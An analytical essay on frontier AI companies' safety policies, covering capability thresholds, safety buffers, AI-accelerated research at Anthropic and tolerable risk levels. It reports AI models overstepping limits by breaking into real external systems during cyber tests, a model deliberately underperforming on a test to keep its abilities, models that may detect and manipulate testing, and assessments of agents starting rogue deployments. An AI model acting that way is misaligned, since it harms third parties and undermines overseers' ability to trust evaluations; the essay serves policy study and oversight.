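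The record therefore fits a company that was trying to describe a real danger but also benefited from most of its revisions. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by judging each model under both the old and new wording for one reporting period. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on each of the two changed thresholds, and the admission about uplift shows that the change to the biological threshold may have mattered.

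### "Has crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

Two companies with identical thresholds will act at different times if one waits for proof that a model is dangerous and the other requires proof that it is safe. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold. But since July 2026, Anthropic's automated research threshold has counted as met only "if we determine" that it has been.

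Suppose Anthropic's staff see a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards if its policy required action unless the chance was below 5%, but not if the policy required action only when the chance was above 50%. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the estimated chance is between 5% and 50%.

Recent models seem to have been in this range. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic said the threshold had still not been met, but it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

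METR then examined the August report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A plausible crossing would have been enough to require action under the 2025 rule, but not under the July 2026 definition.

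The burden of proof matters more as tests become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models already score near the top of its clearest tests, so those tests no longer register improvements and cannot show that a model is below a threshold. The company must therefore act if it has to prove safety, but these tests give it no reason to act if someone has to prove danger.

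Under the stricter rule, a company with poor tests could treat every new model as dangerous and spend money on safeguards that some models did not need. This is tolerable when the safeguards are affordable. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but it applied the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Both companies already had filters they could use.

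Anthropic's 2025 policy required protection against theft by states at the higher of its two automated research levels, and Anthropic did not expect to have that protection in time. For automated research, it also stopped requiring itself to prove that a model was below the threshold. Its newer threshold for misaligned models applies when it is merely "plausible" that a model could carry out serious sabotage, but the main consequence for Anthropic is a written assessment. Companies have been willing to act on weak evidence of danger when the required response was manageable. "Cannot be ruled out" is therefore a workable standard for requiring filters, but a company is unlikely to keep it voluntarily when it would mean a long pause.

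### Training, internal use or release

A company can apply a threshold when it trains a model, when its own staff begin using it, or when it offers the model to customers. For misuse, applying it when the model is offered to customers is often early enough, because a terrorist without access to the model gets no help from it, provided that nobody steals the weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates, based on the researchers' own rough assumptions, that for the most advanced models only internal use clearly keeps the expected harm from cyberattacks acceptably low.

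A check before release comes too late for dangers that begin inside the company. A model can speed up AI research before it is released. A misaligned model could also tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence its developer uses to judge whether they are safe. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, and expects the danger of sabotage to arise first in models that AI companies use heavily themselves.

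For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to become substantially easier within months.

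Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

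CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar failure (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

These incidents weaken the case for relying on a check before release, but an earlier threshold would not solve the problem of harm during testing. A company has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and in these incidents the tests themselves did the damage. Companies therefore need rules for isolating every capable model on a correctly configured network during testing, whatever the results.

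Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did not broadly slow its development, and its policy did not require it to, since neither the incidents nor the higher estimate had automatic consequences.

Defenders can reply that the policies now cover some internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

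A policy that also covers unreleased models improves on one that applies only to products. Without that coverage, the public might have learned much less about Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use the model heavily for tasks such as writing software and automating engineering work.

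However, the new rules mostly require Anthropic to explain its decisions, often after it has made them. The 30-day period begins when the company determines that the risk is greater, and by then the model may have been in use for weeks. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but the policy includes no general commitment to delay that use if the review goes badly. OpenAI's Critical threshold is stricter as written, because it requires safeguards during development.

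A company could also base its thresholds on how it uses AI, which it can measure long before a release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A policy could, for example, require closer monitoring once AI does more than a stated share of the research. The company could check that share every week, and embedded evaluators could check it too. The share would be a rough guide to the danger, but it would be much harder to dispute than whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

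## Whether the safety buffers are wide enough

Even a clear threshold is of little use if a company discovers a dangerous ability only after its model has it. Companies try to prevent this with a safety buffer, which is the gap between the capability level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous. Critics object that these buffers are too narrow for the speed at which models now improve.

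A buffer has to allow for four things:

- A model becomes more capable between one test and the next.
- Weak elicitation makes a test understate what the model can already do.
- The company or its users improve a finished model with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.
- The company needs time to build safeguards once the alarm has gone off.

Several modest increases in capability can use up a safety buffer because they multiply. Suppose a model's effective compute doubles before the next test, the testers missed abilities worth a factor of 1.5, and users later find a technique worth another doubling. Together these make a factor of 6 (2 × 1.5 × 2), which would exhaust a sixfold buffer before the company had started on its safeguards.

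### The fourfold and sixfold rules

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements that needed no new training run. It promised to design the tests to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and tests come at every fourfold increase. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm is set at 100 units. A model tested at 99 passes and may not be tested again until 396, when the alarm goes off with a factor of about 1.5 still left. With a threefold buffer, the alarm is set at 200. A model tested at 199 passes and could reach 796, well into the dangerous range, before its next test.

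In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". The new version of the policy acknowledged the problem and no longer promised a factor of six.

It is hard to show that a model is a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level, because a company has to know how the model's abilities will change as compute grows. A model that completes 30% of a set of laboratory tasks today might complete 40% or 80% of them after a sixfold increase, and the company would also have to know which score marks the danger. In 2024, Anthropic thought the lack of quantitative predictions posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added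 that such predictions might become necessary.

### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

A buffer matters to a company for the time it gives. In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together increase effective compute ninefold. If this takes a year, effective compute grows by a factor of *k* in 12 × ln *k* / ln 9 months. At double that rate, or 81-fold a year, the same growth takes half as long.

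| Rise in effective compute | What it represents | Time at 9-fold yearly growth | Time at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The whole buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 | The interval between tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5 | What remains if the alarm goes off as late as possible | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.2 | What remains of the whole buffer after a later improvement worth a factor of 5 | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

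Testing every three months as well would usually have caught a model earlier. At the normal rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months, so a model that had narrowly missed setting off the alarm would still have a factor of about 3.5 left at the next test, or a factor of 2 at the doubled rate.

Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, and its Risk Reports now appear every three to six months. At the doubled rate, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, which would take a model from just below the level that triggers the alarm to well past the dangerous level. This is the worst case, because Anthropic also tests new models between reports. Even so, a schedule that was reasonable in 2024 could leave no margin at the speed Anthropic's policy now treats as dramatic acceleration.

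Safeguards take time too. Anthropic published its plans for the Level 3 filters and security controls in October 2024 and put them in place seven months later, in May 2025. If it had waited for a late alarm, it would have had 2.2 months. It succeeded because it started long before its tests required it to. Smaller improvements can also take a while. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company held up the first stage of training a new frontier model while it strengthened its protection against theft.

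No plausible buffer is wide enough for safeguards that take years to build. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed hackers might require pausing for years. In two years, effective compute grows 81-fold at the normal rate and more than 6,000-fold at the doubled rate. Models that were nowhere near dangerous would trigger a warning threshold set that far ahead, and nobody knows how to design a test for it. A company that needs such safeguards has to start building them without waiting for a test result, or be ready to stop.

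These figures also assume steady growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, describes a jump in capability that would have taken more than eight months at the earlier pace. At ninefold yearly growth, eight months is a factor of about 4.3, slightly more than the interval at which Anthropic had originally promised to test. A sixfold buffer would have covered the jump with a factor of only 1.4 to spare. Later progress could be slower if the jump partly reflects an unusually large model, or tests for which Anthropic had optimised. But a buffer has to cover sudden jumps as well as average growth, and capabilities no longer improve as smoothly as they did when Anthropic judged the missing buffer harmless.

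### Improvements after the test

A company can't retest a model after every improvement its users make. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it produce several answers and choose the best. The paper estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on the same benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

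A factor of 5 would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's buffer, and a factor of 20 would have been more than three times the buffer. The techniques were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

The study covers models from 2023, and developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. A model that already reasons step by step gains little when a user asks it to, so the same techniques would probably improve a current model less. Each estimate also came from particular benchmarks, and a method that helps with school mathematics may do nothing for laboratory work.

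The more recent figures, such as the improvement of up to 59% on the simulated network attack, mostly concern how much computation people use to run a model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users do. Wildeford was speaking loosely, and neither figure converts directly into effective compute. But both suggest that a test run with little computation can badly underestimate what a well-funded user, or the company itself, could do with the same model.

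Weak elicitation causes the same kind of error before the model is released. In 2024, some of Anthropic's tests did not let the model take the best of several attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous step in 20% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt measures a 20% success rate, but a user who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success will get one about 89% of the time. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models substantially. It has since tracked such gaps, which reduces the error but cannot eliminate it, because testers can try only the techniques they know about.

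### Tests that no longer give a warning

A buffer also depends on a test whose score still rises as the model approaches the danger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. A model that can do this gets nearly everything right on an ordinary programming test, so developers can no longer use the test as a warning. Kinniment and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI research in general.

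Harder tests would restore the warning for a while, but they take time to build, and the faster models improve, the sooner they outgrow the tests. Companies have therefore turned to other evidence, such as staff surveys on how much the models help. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

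METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had considered only whether a model could fully automate research. AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which could also lead to a catastrophe. METR still accepted that the risk from the models in question was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after their release. It recommended that Anthropic look for measures that would reveal acceleration earlier.

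Another problem is that a model may behave better or perform worse when it recognises that it is being tested. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The setup was artificial and the model is now old, but the experiment showed that a model can hide an ability without being trained to.

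PulseAugur, a news aggregator, reports that METR raised a related concern about Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, since a model that knows it is being watched may conceal bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and declines to guarantee that it can always make a strong case that its models will not commit sabotage, because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

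A company can allow for capability growth or weak elicitation by estimating the likely error and adding a buffer. A wider buffer would not solve the problem of a model that deliberately underperforms on evaluations, because the size of the error then depends on the model and could be largest for the most capable ones. For that problem, the company needs other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real work or research that examines its internal processing for signs of hidden abilities.

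### What replaced the number

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept a fourfold rise in effective compute as one trigger for a full set of tests. The other trigger was six months of accumulated improvements to fine-tuning and elicitation. Staff would informally forecast whether test results were likely to improve before the next round, then judge whether the model was far enough below the threshold, rather than prove a sixfold buffer. In making such a forecast, they can consider information that a fixed buffer leaves out, such as a new training method, but outsiders cannot check whether the remaining margin is a factor of six or two.

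The 2026 rewrite relies even more on judgement. Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it argues each case separately in its Risk Reports. It also suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, before the one for automated research. These would act as a buffer, but as of July Anthropic had only raised the possibility.

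Google DeepMind also set a numerical buffer in its 2024 framework, where it aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it instead described an alert threshold that shows when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It said it might test more often, or move the threshold, if progress became too fast for its buffer. This is a better principle than a fixed factor of six because the margin is supposed to grow when models improve faster. However, Google DeepMind did not promise to make these adjustments or say how fast progress would have to be to trigger them.

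The alert has worked at least once. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. The company thought a later version might reach that level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI originally planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a tighter interval than Anthropic's. Its 2025 framework has no such figure. Part of its margin comes from having two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, which should give OpenAI some experience with the danger before a model becomes Critical. But the time between the two levels can vary. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5, which testers tried on the simulated network in April 2026, as High for cyberattacks. By August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That left about four months between the two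 models to prepare safeguards that had to work during development as well as after release.

| Company | Original testing interval | Later approach to margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Informal forecasts from 2024, then a separate argument in each Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | An alert threshold that the company may adjust |
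| OpenAI | More than a twofold rise | Two levels, with earlier safeguards at the higher one |

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress, and the estimates were so close to that threshold that a safety margin mattered a great deal. In the public version of its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had become a key reason for the faster progress since then.

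The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no practical importance. If normal growth is ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last only about two days longer at 1.97 than at 2, and no measurement of AI progress is nearly that precise. A cautious company would have treated the two figures as the same.

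In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it amended this passage to say that it had already failed to notice one in time. It also said it "may imminently meet" its threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic had also disclosed that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control.

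METR published its findings three days later. Its review of the August report called the line an "early warning threshold". An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so METR could think it plausible that the July models had crossed the line and still agree that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's agreement is evidence that Anthropic had not already caused an unacceptable risk by missing the line, if it did miss it, but not evidence about the models that followed.

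The larger study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on extensive internal data, much of it redacted from the public version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result by saying that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Brinsa describes it more exactly. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

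The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Including unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump. But a slow period before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

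The table shows how long a sixfold buffer would last at each of these speeds if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year. The estimates do not all use the same baseline, so the times are approximate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress | Duration of a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 | 7.5 months |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 5.0 months |
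| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 5.2 months (3.5 to 6.5) |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 | 4.9 months |
| Faster pace that would not have surprised METR | 3 | 3.3 months |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding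 up the company's research.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a report on its safety tests. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and said the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

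Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and would publish more reports. Its policy says that at this threshold it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, and internal testing that finds more ways around its filters than paid outside testers do. Before the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models and announced the training delay of at least six weeks, neither of which the policy required.

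### How much faster progress could become

A buffer set for twice the normal speed would also be too narrow if the acceleration continued. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the acceleration could continue and that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Cotra's argument splits effective compute into two parts, training compute and better algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration, each grows threefold a year. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve 27-fold (81 / 3) for effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year, which means making three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal speed.

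For algorithmic progress to speed up, researchers must speed up by more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by some factor speeds up algorithmic progress by only the square root of that factor. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers who progress faster also use up the easy ideas faster. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

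The match between the polls and Cotra's figure is interesting but weak evidence. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose, and a different assumption about experiments would change Cotra's figure considerably. The calculation still shows how a large gain in personal productivity can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. It also shows why measures of how AI is used inside a company could give earlier warning than the capabilities of finished models, since researchers have to speed up first.

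Cotra's larger worry is that better models will further speed up researchers, who will then build better models sooner. If Anthropic reached four times its normal pace, a sixfold buffer would last about 2.4 months. Diminishing returns could prevent this, and Cotra says labour has to keep growing faster just to sustain the current pace. But according to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A buffer based on such a forecast would have been far too narrow.

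### Whether an imprecise buffer is better than none

Anthropic argues that nobody can yet calculate a precise buffer, and that a company should not promise what it cannot measure. The first claim is correct. If specialists with extensive internal data cannot tell whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, saying that a model is exactly six times below a danger line would be false precision.

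But uncertainty is a reason to leave a wider buffer, and a company can do that without knowing exactly how far away the danger is. It could plan for the faster end of the plausible range. At three times the normal speed, a fourfold rise takes 2.5 months, so a company that wanted to keep testing at least once per fourfold rise could test every two months. It could also add a buffer to a threshold for the rate of progress. If Anthropic had set an alert at 1.5 times the normal speed for a threshold at 2, METR's figure of 1.97 would have triggered it in August, regardless of the dispute over the last few hundredths.

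Wider buffers produce more false alarms. Testing is expensive, and a company that raises an alarm for every new model may stop taking alarms seriously. False alarms are manageable if the first alarm requires only more frequent tests, closer monitoring and an early start on safeguards. They would be much harder to manage if every alarm meant a pause. Anthropic's suggestion of earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards would make wide buffers more practical, and it does not depend on the precise predictions that the company says it cannot make.

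A second defence is that Anthropic now acts on forecasts. Its threshold counts as met if the company expects progress to double, even if it hasn't yet observed this. Zinner explains that this matters because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time benchmark scores show it. A company that announces it has met a threshold based on future models gives itself some time, and the policy didn't require Anthropic to wait until it was certain either way.

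It is unclear how much time the forecast gained, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. If Anthropic crossed the threshold only in November or later, the forecast provided a margin. If it had already crossed by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the determination came almost four months late. At the doubled rate, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time, the most Anthropic once allowed between tests.

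A forecast also protects people only if the company uses the time to prepare. At the doubled rate, a six-week delay postpones at most a 1.7-fold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days before using a new model in research postpones less than a 1.2-fold increase. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants regulators to begin with would postpone a two- to threefold increase. All of these waits would help a company finish safeguards that were nearly ready, but even the longest is less than half the seven months Anthropic took to turn its plans for the Level 3 safeguards into working ones.

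## How much risk the policies accept

Responsible scaling policies start from what a model can do and mostly leave the tolerable risk unstated. Even if a company stays well below every capability threshold, the public still won't know how likely a catastrophe is. Older dangerous industries usually decide first how much risk is tolerable, then work out which designs and precautions will keep them within that limit.

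Siméon Campos made this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), a month after Anthropic published its first policy. In standard risk management, as he describes it, an organisation first states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each item, and adds precautions until every estimate is within the limit. While it operates, it monitors the risks and reports them to the people exposed.

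Campos compares METR's proposal with ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. He thinks tests for dangerous abilities belong to the monitoring stage and cannot replace an estimate of the risk. A company that relies on them may pass all its own tests without arguing that a model which passes is safe. He also complains that Anthropic called accidental risks "unlikely" without explaining what that meant. He has a low opinion of the ISO standard too, and reports that experts from the medical device industry consider it extremely weak.

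Nuclear power is his main example of a numerical limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to limit the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year. American utilities ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best plants now operating achieve about 1 in a million. Core damage need not kill anyone, and the Three Mile Island accident caused no known deaths. The limit therefore applies to an intermediate event, much as a capability threshold does, but AI companies do not attach a probability to theirs.

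In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, checked Anthropic's policy against British government guidance and looked for comparable limits in other industries. It considered events that kill at least 1,000 people, which it took to be Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe at the time. The highest frequencies that other industries tolerate ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. "Broadly acceptable" frequencies were generally a hundred times lower. IAPS judged, without measuring the risk, that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more than this. The range of tolerated frequencies spans a factor of a million, so a company can't tell from it which limit to choose.

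### How the policies scored in December 2025

Campos later worked with Stelling and others to test the policies against these principles. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria from a framework that Campos and others had published earlier in 2025. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency.

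Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the results for each area. Its last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
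| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Analysis and evaluation, which includes stating a tolerable risk, was the weakest area by the last column. No company reached 25% for defining its tolerance, even though one criterion could be met with a description in words, such as a scenario the company would not allow. Policies used terms like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. No company published a probability or severity for the dangers it had identified. Companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had yet listed.

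The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped one of the companies, G42, write its policy, which came third. The scores measure whether a policy describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. The finding about tolerance is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can search the policies for a stated limit.

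An explicit limit also lets outsiders see when a company backs away from it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### What a numerical limit would demand

Take the loosest limit that IAPS found, one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and apply it to the risk that a model adds by helping novices make biological weapons. The calculation needs three inputs, which are invented here:

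- There is a 10% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt with the model's help.
- The model raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point.
- A successful attack kills a million people on average.

The model then adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 attacks a year, or one in 1,000 years, which is ten times the limit. At a million deaths per attack, that is an expected 1,000 extra deaths a year.

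To comply, the company would have to cut the added chance of success to 0.1 percentage points, for example with filters that stop nine out of ten attackers, and show that it had done so. If 3,000 novices tried to make a weapon with the filtered model and all failed, the company could be about 95% confident that their chance of success was below 0.1%, but no such trial is possible. In a trial that Anthropic described in its February 2026 Risk Report, participants only had to write a plan over two days, and specialists then graded it. At the strict end of IAPS's range, the limit on the added chance of success would be one in a billion.

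The answer also moves a great deal when a single input changes tenfold.

| Change to the inputs | Extra attacks | Expected extra deaths a year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000 | 10 times over |
| An attempt is ten times less likely | 1 in 10,000 years | 100 | At the limit |
| The model adds ten times as much to the chance of success | 1 in 100 years | 10,000 | 100 times over |
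| An attack kills a tenth as many people | 1 in 1,000 years | 100 | 10 times over |

If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected toll could be anywhere from one to a million deaths a year.

### Whether such numbers give false precision

A company can reasonably reply that a figure this loose barely counts as an estimate, and that publishing "1,000 deaths a year" would suggest knowledge nobody has. In February, Anthropic gave three reasons for its uncertainty about biological weapons. It does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and its tests use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

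*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* supports this reply for biology, where it finds too little evidence to set any numerical minimum. It does give figures for cyberattacks, but they start from an uncertain estimate that worldwide damage without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

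Campos answers that nuclear analysts faced the same problem in the 1970s, when serious accidents were too rare for their frequency to be measured directly, and that they improved with practice. The comparison is limited because nobody has records for terrorists who use AI like those engineers have for reactor parts. A reactor's pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure the failure rates and combine them into an estimate for the whole plant.

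A stronger answer is that even a very wide range shows people where they disagree. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report split the danger from novel biological weapons into steps and gave a range for each. It put the chance that a given group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

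Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The report's overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are exactly ten times higher, which would fit an assumption of ten such groups.

Because the estimate listed its inputs, Mowshowitz could say which ones he rejected, which a rating of "low" would not have allowed. He thinks a large country that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try, that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that the figure for use is far too low given the history of accidental releases.

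The high estimate is 1 in 500 per year, 20 times IAPS's loosest limit, and the low estimate is one-twentieth of that limit. Whether the danger is acceptable therefore depends on the tolerance a company chooses and on which estimate it acts on. Calling the danger "low" conceals which estimate the company used. The figures seem to cover the whole danger from novel weapons, not just AI's contribution, so they do not show that Anthropic's models exceed any limit.

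### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* builds on a 2024 proposal by Koessler and colleagues, who recommended that companies use risk estimates to set their capability thresholds. Staff would then test models against those thresholds as usual, without calculating the expected deaths for each release. The company and outside experts could make the difficult estimate carefully and well before a launch.

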